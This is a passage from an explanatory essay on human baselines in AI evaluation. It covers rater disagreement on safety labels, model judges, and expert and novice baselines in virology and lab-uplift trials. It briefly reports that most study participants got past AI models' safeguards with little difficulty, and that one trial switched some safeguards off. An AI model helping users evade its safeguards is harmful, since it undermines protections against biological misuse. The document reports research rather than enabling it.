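To reduce disagreement, a developer needs to know its cause. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) reanalysed DICES by fitting simple rules, such as "unsafe if the reply changes the subject after a false claim", to each person's labels. They then looked for rules that the experts' labels did not follow.

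Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the *user* said something harmful, although the task was to rate the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions would help. Others objected when the chatbot dodged a harmful remark without rejecting it, or asked a friendly follow-up question about it. The experts had labelled these examples safe, but the policy did not cover them, so the policy's writers would need to decide how to treat them. Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between groups that may reflect values. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, raters with a college education tended to call the reply unsafe, while those with less education tended to call it safe. The fitted rules are reconstructions, and the same method reproduced AI annotators' labels with only 71% to 83% accuracy, so the rules give only a plausible account of a person's reasons.

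Using AI models as annotators doesn't eliminate variation in harm ratings. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot replies in the drugs, weapons and banned substances category of BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples. If one model in a pair labeled all the disputed replies as violations, swapping it for the other would change the violation rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. If each model labeled half of them as violations, the rate would stay the same, but different replies would be counted.

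Oesterling and colleagues estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the dataset. This is a bold extrapolation from five models to people and from one harm category to all of them. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three small Qwen models. All are weak by late-2026 standards, and newer models may agree more often.

### A written policy or a population

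Researchers disagree about what a safety label should represent. It could record whether a reply breaks a written policy, or how some population feels about it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the policy approach prescriptive and the population approach descriptive. They argue that either is legitimate, but that most datasets follow neither properly.

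Sixty people, divided into three groups of 20, each labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
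| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinions. A developer who gives raters a one-sentence definition is therefore probably measuring the raters' opinions, even if the developer reports the results as policy violations.

One practical reason for a written policy is that a company has to moderate content by one set of rules. When trained raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap. Critics can also read the policy and challenge it. But whoever chooses the policy may ignore the people it affects most. High agreement shows that raters understood the rules, but the rules could still be bad.

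Labels that represent a population preserve minority views, but they are expensive. Researchers must say which population they mean and may need dozens or hundreds of its members to rate each item. They also have trouble telling a sincere minority view from a mistake, because they have no rule to check the ratings against.

Some newer benchmarks combine the two approaches. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) gives annotators written standards but has them judge harm within the legal and social context of a particular country. *BabelSafe* (2026) uses five AI models to apply written safety rules in many languages. Even with these rules, its labels matched those of human annotators only 81.6% of the time on average.

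The choice of raters should depend on the claim being tested. A claim that the model rarely breaks its developer's rules needs labels based on those rules, while a claim that few Americans would object to its replies needs ratings from a sample of Americans. The experts in DICES write guidelines for raters, while the crowd was recruited for its diversity. Part of the 34% disagreement between them may therefore come from the two groups answering different questions, rather than from mistakes by either group.

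### A model judge of behaviour

Other safety tests put a model in a difficult situation and score what it does. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios about topics such as honesty, manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each response from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 was a pass, 3 was borderline, and 1 or 2 was a fail.

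To check this judge, Petrova and Burden had five people score the responses in each of 50 scenarios. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the people's average scores, and 84% were within one point of them. But the judge and the people agreed on the category for only 70% of the scenarios.

These figures are compatible because correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a judge always scored one point higher than people did, the correlation would be perfect, but every response that people considered borderline would pass. The sample also made agreement on categories harder, because the judge had given 30 of the 50 scenarios a 3 or a 4, the scores on either side of the pass mark. Agreement may be higher on the full benchmark if clear cases are more common there.

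The judge and the people agreed much less about reasons. Each scenario listed specific faults, and the faults the judge chose matched those chosen by the human majority with an F1 of only 0.11. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking models than for helping a developer decide what to fix.

Small gaps between scores mean little, even for ranking models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 90.0% of the scenarios and GPT-5.2 passed 87.1%, but a slightly stricter judge might remove that difference. Mistral Large 3 passed only 42.8%, and a change in strictness is unlikely to close so large a gap. The judge was itself a Claude model, and Claude models took the top two places, although Petrova and Burden found negligible bias in its scores for other Claude models.

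### Virologists, biologists and chemists

In tests of dangerous knowledge, experts usually set the human baseline. METR (2026) explains that until recently, companies could cite models' below-expert scores on biology tests to help rule out serious risks. Models now beat experts on most of those tests.

The best-known case is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took it. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), this result held within the experts' own sub-areas. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

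The experts' average score was 22%, largely because of how the test is scored. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no others. An expert who judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time would get the question right 26% of the time.

Beating 94% of experts is a stronger result than beating their average, but it still leaves some experts ahead, which would be two people in a panel of 36. The experts also worked alone and briefly, so the result does not show what a laboratory team could do in a week.

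The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a broader group of experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025 and describes two private tests, in biology and chemistry, with more than 280 open-ended questions each. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first passed the experts' biology score in early 2024 and later exceeded it by 60%, which implies a model score of about 61%.

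AISI counted people as experts if they had a doctorate in biology or chemistry, or experience it considered equivalent, such as at least four years in biosecurity policy. The tests include laboratory techniques, which a policy specialist may know little about, so this definition could have lowered the expert baseline. But the experts would have had to average 61% to match the models in biology, so a stricter definition would probably have shrunk the models' lead there without reversing it.

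### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

If a developer adds safeguards once a model outscores experts, comparing the model with weak experts leads the developer to add them too early, which may block legitimate questions from scientists. Comparing it with strong experts can delay the safeguards until after the model has become dangerous.

In AISI's biology tests, models scored 40% below the expert baseline in 2022 and 60% above it in 2025. Their scores rose from about 23% to 61%, or roughly 13 points a year. At that pace, setting the baseline 10 points too high would delay the warning by about nine months.

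A company benefits from comparing its model with strong performers if it wants to call the model safe, and with weak performers if it wants to advertise the model as superhuman. A cautious evaluator would therefore compare a model with the best available experts before calling it superhuman, but would not treat a score below theirs as evidence that the model is harmless, because the people who might misuse it usually know much less than those experts.

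### From a high score to a capable novice

A model's score shows which questions it can answer. The risk also depends on what people can do with those answers. Testing that requires comparing people who have access to the model with similar people who don't.

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices had either the internet alone or the internet and several leading AI models of mid-2025. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, compared with 22% for experts. Novices also did better with AI on six of the other seven sets.

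However, when a model outscored experts, its users did not always do so. On a test of molecular biology, the AI models alone scored 49% and the experts scored 33%, but novices with AI scored 25%. Only ten people answered the written questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Safeguards did little to stop participants with AI, 89.6% of whom gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

Laboratory work also requires manual skill, which written tests can't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, who spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to use the internet either alone or with AI models that had some safeguards switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

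| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The trial did not find that AI helped people complete the core sequence, but it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Results for individual tasks suggest that AI helped modestly. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

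Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why the models' high test scores did not lead to more success. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect details in one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows hand movements better than text does.

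The trial may also understate what AI can do for a determined person. METR's essay, by someone who helped run the trial, points out that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

AISI's findings are less reassuring. The odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for those with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times as high. The article also quotes AISI's finding that novices "can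 succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. This shows that success is possible, but not how many novices would have succeeded without AI, which the control group in Hong and colleagues' trial measured.

Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

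Such trials are too slow to run before every release. This one cost $1.9 million and took more than a year for a team of four, and four leading models came out while it was under way. METR proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run in between. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop.

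## How many people and how many items are needed

Many human baselines come from only a handful of people because testing people is expensive. Adding questions usually costs much less than recruiting more specialists, but it can't make up for having too few people, even if thousands of questions make a test look precise. Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics from educational testing, explains why.

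### Where the variation comes from

Lee Cronbach and colleagues published the first full treatment of generalizability theory in 1972. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, introduces it with an imaginary researcher measuring how well people write. Scores vary because some people write better, some essay topics are harder and some raters are stricter. They also vary because a person may do well on one topic and badly on another, which statisticians call an interaction. The researcher estimates how much variance each source contributes, then calculates how much error would remain with more topics or more raters. In Brennan's example, topics cause more of the error than raters do, so adding topics reduces error more than adding raters, and a fourth rater would make little difference.

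That researcher wants to measure how individual writers differ, but a human baseline estimates a population's average, so differences between people become a source of error. Brennan (1993), in *Some Measurement Characteristics of Aggregated Versus Individual Scores*, describes a 60-question mathematics test whose reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.92 for comparing students but 0.86 for comparing schools, even though the average school had about 145 test-takers. More questions would measure each student more precisely, but each school's average would still depend on which students it happened to have that year.

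Suppose everyone in a sample answers every item. The standard error of their mean score, which is roughly how far it would typically fall from the true average if researchers repeated the study with new people and new items, is

SE = √( P²/n + I²/k + R²/(n × k) )

- n is the number of people, and k is the number of items.
- P is the standard deviation of people's underlying skill, in points.
- I is the standard deviation of the items' difficulty.
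- R is the standard deviation of everything else: the interaction between people and items, plus slips and lucky guesses.

Adding items shrinks the second and third terms but leaves P²/n as it was.

### Five people or fifty

Suppose P is 12 points, I is 20 and R is 40, which would fit a right-or-wrong test on which the average person scores about 69%. The standard errors are:

| People | 100 items | 1,000 items | Unlimited items |
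|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With five people, the standard error is at least 12/√5 = 5.4 points, however many items they answer. With 100 items, it is at least 20/√100 = 2 points, however many people take the test.

A 95% confidence interval usually extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. With five people the multiplier is 2.78, because researchers estimate the spread from the same five scores. Even with unlimited items, the interval extends about 15 points either way. If an AI system scores 6 points above the five people's mean, its true lead over the average person could be between −9 and +21 points. With 50 people the interval extends 3.4 points either way, so the true lead is probably between 2.6 and 9.4 points.

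The five people in the first worked example, who scored between 40 and 90, differ even more. The AI system led their mean by 14 points, but the interval extends about 24 points either way, so their scores can't establish that the system beats the average person in the population they came from.

The number of people needed rises steeply as the lead shrinks. This table assumes a standard deviation of 12 points, unlimited items and a precisely known AI score:

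| Observed lead | People needed for the 95% interval to exclude a tie |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 4 |
| 12 points | 7 |
| 6 points | 18 |
| 3 points | 64 |
| 1 point | about 560 |

These are minimums. If the true lead is 6 points, a study with 18 people has only about an even chance of producing an interval that excludes a tie, because the observed lead will often be smaller than 6. About 34 people would raise that chance to 80%.

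Researchers can hide this problem by treating every answer as independent. If five people each answer 1,000 items, treating the 5,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, an eighth of the correct figure. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same kind of mistake in tests that AI models score. In its simulations, 95% intervals that ignored differences between judges and prompts contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because the intervals kept shrinking but the error from judges and prompts did not.

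*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report a confidence interval or standard error for the human baseline. But neither would reveal a badly chosen sample, because both are calculated as if the test-takers were drawn at random from the reference population. Fifty volunteers from one university might not be a random sample of that population.

### The average person and the share of people

Testing more people shrinks the standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average score, but not the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores differ. With thousands of test-takers, researchers could be certain that a system scores 6 points above the average person even though many people score higher than the system.

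If people's scores follow a bell curve, one can estimate the share of people a system outscores from its lead over their average score, divided by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 12 points, a 6-point lead puts the system above about 69% of people, a 12-point lead above about 84%, and a 24-point lead above about 98%.

With 50 test-takers, uncertainty about the average means the 69% could be anywhere from about 59% to 78%. With five, it could be anywhere from 23% to 96%. Even that range is too narrow, because the standard deviation of 12 is also an estimate. Five scores with a standard deviation of 12 could easily come from a population whose standard deviation is anywhere from 7 to 34.

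Counting how many people a system outscores avoids assuming that human scores follow a bell curve. If a system outscores 35 of 50 randomly chosen people, it probably outscores between 56% and 81% of the population. If it outscores all five people in a sample, we can be 95% confident only that it outscores at least 55% of the population. Outscoring all 50 people in a sample would raise that figure to 94%. The system would have to outscore all 299 people in a sample for us to be 95% confident that it had reached the 99th percentile, the level that Burnell and colleagues prefer to "best person".

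### Giving people and AI the same items

If people and an AI system are tested on different items, one side may get an easier set by chance. Testing both on the same items removes much of this error, because a hard set lowers both scores. It removes more when the items that are hard for people are also hard for the system.

Suppose 50 people and an AI system each answer 100 items, item difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points for both, and the system makes enough attempts to average out its own randomness.

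| Items | Standard error of the AI system's lead |
|---|---|
| Different items | 3.3 points |
| Same items, difficulty correlates at 0.5 | 2.7 points |
| Same items, difficulty correlates at 0.9 | 2.0 points |

A 6-point lead is inconclusive in the first row and clear in the last. With five people, giving the AI the same items as the people would reduce the standard error only from 6.3 to 5.7 points, because most of the error comes from differences between people. It would not reduce the error at all if the items that are hard for people were no harder than the rest for AI, which was nearly true of METR's tasks of two to 30 minutes.

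Most of the SuperGLUE comparisons did not have this benefit. Scoring the systems on only the questions that people had answered would have removed some of the error without testing more people.

Whether item difficulty counts as error depends on the claim. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, write that no definition of a replication is universally correct. A researcher has to decide whether repeating the study would mean new people, new items or both. Messing describes guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that makes a similar distinction between a system's accuracy on a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. Mercor's 12 accountants and four tasks give fairly good evidence about those four tasks but much weaker evidence about accounting in general.

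### Strict raters and shared raters

The same arithmetic applies when people rate AI outputs. On *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI for language teaching, 27% to 33% of the variance in practitioners' ratings came from some raters being stricter than others. Suppose the share is 30% and five raters each score the same 200 outputs. Differences in strictness alone give the average rating a standard error of √(0.30/5) = 0.24 standard deviations. Treating the 1,000 ratings as independent would give a standard error of 0.03.

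When the same raters score two systems, their strictness affects both equally and cancels out, but raters may also prefer different systems' styles, which doesn't cancel out. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this effect with nine AI judges, who scored systems from 0 to 5. With one judge and 30 items, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, before the difference could be distinguished from noise. With one judge and unlimited items, they would still have had to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points.

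A better panel could detect smaller differences, because Anand included a deliberately weak judge. The problem almost disappeared when judges chose between two answers, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

Asking the same judge again improves reliability only slightly. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with artificial data in which five runs of one AI judge would raise reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four runs spread over two judges and two versions of the instructions would raise it to 0.88.

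### Simulating a contest with a known winner

When researchers compare two real models, they rarely know which one is better, so they can't tell how often a test picks the wrong one. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by simulating both the models and the raters.

1. They fitted a statistical model to a real set of ratings, to capture how items differ and how much people disagree about each one.
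2. They generated new human ratings from it, along with responses from an ideal model, A, that follow the same pattern.
3. They made a worse model, B, by shifting its typical response on each item by a random amount.
4. They measured how much closer A came to the human ratings than B did.
5. They mixed the two models' responses together, so that neither was better, and checked how often chance produced an equally large gap. If it did so less than 5% of the time, the test had enough data.

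They repeated this for different numbers of items and ratings per item. The table shows the smallest sufficient budget they found for two datasets, and the split between items and ratings per item that worked best. The score is the average distance between a model's mean response and the mean human rating.

| Largest shift in B's responses | Toxic comments | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 items × 100 raters | 200 items × 100 raters |
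| 0.1 | 20 items × 100 raters | 400 items × 10 raters |
| 0.2 | 10 items × 50 raters | 200 items × 1 rater |

On the toxic comments, each halving of the shift multiplied the required number of ratings by four or five, close to the fourfold increase that the standard error formula predicts. Homan and colleagues concluded that even five to ten ratings per item are often too few. With 1,000 items, their comparisons needed at least 25 raters per item on this score.

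Copying the smallest designs in the table would be unwise. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere, so any ten comments can reveal its weakness. A real model might handle insults well but miss coded racism, and ten comments could easily include no coded racism.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Researchers who can pay for 2,500 ratings could collect one rating for each of 2,500 items, or five ratings from different people for each of 500 items. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) compare this choice to judging a restaurant by having 1,000 people try one meal each or 20 people try the same 50 meals.

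Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated the choice between more raters and more items for labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". The table shows how often the better model scored higher on data resembling the toxic comments. Accuracy compares the model's most common answer with the raters', while total variation compares the full distributions of answers. The simulated models answered each item as many times as there were raters.

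| Items × raters | Better model ahead on accuracy | Better model ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 × 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 500 × 5 | 70% | 78% |
| 100 × 25 | 56% | 77% |
| 25 × 100 | 41% | 82% |
| 10 × 250 | 23% | 87% |

Five raters per item is common, but if two teams independently ran the 500 × 5 test and scored it on accuracy, both would find the better model ahead only about 49% of the time (0.70 × 0.70). Accuracy identifies the better model less often with more raters per item, partly because the test has fewer items. A majority vote over many answers also hides model B's occasional errors, which brings its score closer to the better model's. Ties probably contribute to the lowest percentages, since they are common with only ten items.

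Korn and Welty conclude that one to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. That advice applies to scores that use the whole distribution of opinion. For accuracy, *Forest vs Tree* usually found it best to use one rater or a few per item and spend the money on more items. Even for total variation, which does use the whole distribution, the table shows hardly any advantage for 250 raters over one, though tests of statistical significance usually favoured more than ten.

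*Forest vs Tree* also reports that, for every dataset it examined, 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough on at least one score. But in those simulations, random noise made up 30% of model B's answer probabilities, and comparisons between more closely matched models need more ratings. The researchers had not checked their results by collecting new ratings from people.

### Following each rater across items

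Both of these simulations treated each item's ratings as unrelated to those of other items. In practice, the same person usually rates many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. The May 2026 study by Pandita and colleagues accounted for this by resampling real raters together with their ratings. For DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, the simulation used the same group of raters for every item. For the toxic comments, it used a different group for each batch of 20, as in the original data collection.

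The table gives the smallest sufficient budget when 30% of model B's responses were disturbed at random. The score is the average difference between a model's label distribution and the raters'.

| Dataset | How the simulation drew raters | Ratings needed | Best number of raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | anew for each item | 1,000 | 40 |
| DICES | one group for all items | 1,000 | 100 |
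| Toxic comments | anew for each item | 500 | 9 |
| Toxic comments | one group per batch | 1,000 | 20 |

More raters help because their individual habits average out, as in the first term of the standard-error formula. Exactly how many are best is less certain. The study tested no more than 100 raters per item, so the best number for DICES could be higher. It also tested no numbers between 10 and 20, and with 20% of responses disturbed, the best number for the toxic comments rose only from 8 to 10.

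One rater per toxic comment was still enough for accuracy, but the total number of ratings required rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, with 20% of responses disturbed and the same group of raters rating every item, no total up to 50,000 ratings was enough to separate the models on accuracy.

Researchers can run a simulation of this kind before they recruit anyone. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) estimated that a sample size of 60 would produce the correct ranking of systems in 87% of simulated studies, and a sample size of 80 in 92%. The target was 90%, so a sample size of 80 was chosen for the human comparison.

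### When a few people are enough

When the gap between a model and the human average is large, testing a few people is enough to establish it. Mercor's 12 accountants scored from 0% to about 90%, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 28 points and a confidence interval of about ±18 points around their average on those tasks. Claude Opus 5 beat that average by 63 points, so testing more accountants would be very unlikely to reverse the result.

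In the persuasion experiments, debaters differed so little from one another, compared with the AI systems' lead over them, that a few would have been enough to represent debaters in general. The thousands of conversations were still useful because how far one participant changes their mind in one chat is a very noisy measure of the persuader's skill.

A test needs few annotators when its questions have factual answers that they can look up. If one annotator is right on 98% of yes-or-no questions, the mistakes in the answer key can't reverse a lead of more than 4 points. With three such annotators whose mistakes are independent, a majority vote would be wrong on about 0.1% of questions. After that, money is better spent on more questions, or on more test-takers if the lead is small.

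## How psychological tests set norms, and attempts to do so for AI

Publishers of psychological tests have also had to decide, for about a century, whose scores to compare an individual's with. They test a described sample of people, called a norm group, and interpret everyone else's scores against that group's scores, which are the test's norms.

In the United States, the main guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three associations, of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, now publish it and made the 2014 edition free to read in 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The course slides *Norms and Standardized Scores* quote its rule that norms "should refer to clearly described populations". European psychologists have a more detailed scheme for grading tests, EFPA's *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of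 Psychological and Educational Tests* (2025).

### From a population to a percentile

A publisher defines the population, such as all adults in Spain, and then draws a sample from it. In stratified sampling, the publisher sets the number of people from each group, such as each age band and level of education, so that the sample resembles the population. People who happen to sign up, like many of the online workers who provide AI baselines, are a convenience sample. EFPA says norms from such samples are unlikely to deserve its top rating.

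Weighting can correct a moderately unbalanced sample. Suppose 30% of adults have a degree, but 50% of the sample do. Graduates average 70 points on the test and everyone else averages 50, so the sample's mean is 60. Counting each graduate as 0.6 of a person and everyone else as 1.4 gives the right proportions and a mean of 56. An AI system that scores 58 would be below the unweighted mean and above the weighted one. EFPA advises against weights above 2, so a publisher whose sample has very few people from some group should test more of them.

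EFPA considers a sample of fewer than 200 people too small for most purposes and a sample of 1,000 or more excellent. A sample of 200 may estimate the average well, but only about two of those people will be above the 99th percentile. Microsoft's 21 physicians and Mercor's 12 accountants are therefore far too few to give an AI system a precise percentile.

The norm group and later test-takers should take the test under the same conditions. By EFPA's criteria, norms may be inadequate if later test-takers have a time limit that the norm group didn't have, or if only one of the groups was supervised. The same applies if the publisher changes the questions or instructions after collecting the norms.

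The publisher then converts raw scores into percentile ranks:

percentile rank = (people at or below the score − half of those exactly at it) / everyone × 100

In an example from *Norms and Standardized Scores*, 38 of 52 people score 31 or lower, and three of them score exactly 31. Counting only half of those three gives a score of 31 a percentile rank of (38 − 1.5) / 52 × 100 ≈ 70. Intelligence tests also put scores on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ score compares a person with the general population of the same age (Timmerman, de Vries and Heister, *How to use normref*, 2025), so a child and a pensioner with the same IQ may have answered very different numbers of questions correctly.

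Finally, the publisher describes the norming study in the test's manual. According to the *Standards*, the manual should report the population, the sampling procedure, the participation rate, any weighting and the dates of testing. Psychologists don't always do this. Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban wrote reporting guidelines, *The GRoNC* (2025), because manuals vary so widely that users have trouble judging the norms.

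### Norms that go out of date

Average performance on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century by roughly three IQ points a decade. This rise, called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn, inflates scores measured against old norms. If performance rose at that rate for 20 years after a publisher set the norms, an average person would then score 106 instead of 100, which would place them at the 66th percentile instead of the 50th.

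The *Standards* make the publisher responsible for renewing norms often enough to keep interpretations accurate, but set no deadline. EFPA gives its top rating to norms less than ten years old and rates those 20 years or older as inadequate. The German grading scheme calls for evidence from the past eight years that the norms are still suitable, while the Spanish one rejects norms outright only after 25 years.

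Human baselines for AI can go out of date too, perhaps faster. Programmers and translators now train and work with AI tools, which may have improved or weakened their unaided skills. A baseline from 2019 might therefore be inaccurate for people doing those jobs in 2026. Readers can take this into account only if the evaluator reports when people took the test.

### One score, two norm groups and a pass mark

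Suppose an AI system correctly answers 68 of 100 questions about drug interactions, and human scores in each group follow a bell curve.

| Compared with | Average | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | 50 | 15 | 88th percentile |
| Practising pharmacists | 78 | 8 | 11th percentile |
| A pass mark of 75 | | | fail |

Both percentiles are norm-referenced, meaning they compare the score with other people's scores. The pass mark is criterion-referenced, because it is a fixed standard, however many people meet it. NWEA's *Norm- vs. criterion-referenced in assessment* points out that these are ways of interpreting results, not kinds of test, so results from the same test can be interpreted both ways.

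For a hospital that wants software to check prescriptions, a system's failure to reach the pass mark matters more than its rank at the 88th percentile. Most adults would check prescriptions dangerously badly, so being better than most of them is a poor qualification. Conversely, a system can comfortably pass an easy test and still do worse than nearly everyone.

Variation among raters also affects pass marks, because people usually have to set them. In the widely used Angoff method, judges estimate how likely a barely competent candidate is to answer each question correctly, and the average estimate becomes the pass mark. Suppose five judges' estimates imply pass marks of 62, 65, 70, 71 and 82. The average is 70, so a system that scores 69 fails. Without the strictest judge, the pass mark would be 67 and the system would pass. EFPA considers fewer than five judges inadequate and 15 or more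 excellent, and it expects the judges to agree closely with one another.

AI research has borrowed much more from norm-referenced testing than from pass marks. The three proposals below all express an AI system's ability by how many people could match it.

### Percentile levels without norms

Morris and colleagues proposed their levels in 2023 to describe progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at most tasks. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The next level, "Competent", starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults. "Exceptional" falls between "Expert" and "Superhuman" and starts at the 99th percentile. They rate generality separately, so a chess program can be superhuman at one narrow task.

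The norm group includes only people with the relevant skill, so it changes from task to task. Suppose 80% of adults in a country read fluently and 2% can program. A system that reads as well as the median fluent reader is better than about 60% of all adults, and one that programs as well as the median programmer is better than about 99% of them. Both are rated "Competent". This method makes sense for comparing a system with the people who would otherwise do the work, but the ratings don't show which of the system's abilities is rarest among people.

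Morris and colleagues don't apply their own definition consistently. They rate the image generator DALL·E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but their definition requires it to be better than 90% of people who *can* draw, which is a much stronger claim.

"Levels of AGI" rates AI systems by comparing them with skilled adults, but it had no norms for checking its example ratings, which it calls approximate. It deliberately proposes no benchmark and leaves open which tasks should count and how many a system must master. The levels gave researchers a shared vocabulary, but anyone who wants to assign a level still has to find and test the skilled adults.

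*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a different reference, a "well-educated adult", and scores systems from 0% to 100%, with 100% meaning AGI. This reference is a type of person rather than a norm group. Well-educated adults differ from one another, so calculating a system's percentile would require scores from a sample of them.

### A representative sample of adults

The March 2026 proposal by Burnell and colleagues is closer to what test publishers do. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would test an AI system on several private tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They would then report what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty.

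Burnell and colleagues restrict the sample to educated adults because real work usually involves knowledge that people gain through schooling and develop fully only in adulthood. The restriction probably raises the human baseline, so a system would look somewhat weaker than it would against all adults. It also leaves the population only partly defined, since secondary education differs between countries. EFPA warns that a sample that is 60% German, 25% Italian and 15% British may not be truly international, and expects evidence that translated versions of a test measure the same thing.

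Reporting a percentile for each of the ten faculties, instead of one average, would show when a system reasons brilliantly but learns poorly. But these profiles are easy to misread, because few people are above the median on everything. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample, and one below the median on any faculty has significant weaknesses. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten, and the other ten would have at least one weakness by that standard. A system above the median on all ten would therefore be much more evenly capable than a typical person, who is above the median on about half of them.

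The proposal is a plan for norms, and its profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say good tests are still missing for attention, learning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition.

### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues rate questions by how few people in the world could answer them. The level of a question is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10% can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. Level 5 means one person in 100,000.

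One of their examples comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Students are told that when a man walks, the number of steps he takes per minute divided by the length of a step in metres is about 140. They have to calculate the walking speed of a man whose steps are 0.80 metres long. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, so he covers 112 × 0.80 = 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of the students answered correctly.

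If 19% of the world could also do it, the question's level would be −log₁₀(0.19) ≈ 0.72. But the world includes small children, people who never went to school and people who have forgotten their algebra, so the share could be lower. If it were only 5%, the level would be 1.30.

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate the world population's success rate on each question. The prompt contains the question, its correct answer, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. It also includes instructions to consider differences in age, health, schooling, forgetting and cognitive decline, and to finish with a percentage for the world. The researchers used five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3.1, and 27 wordings of each prompt.

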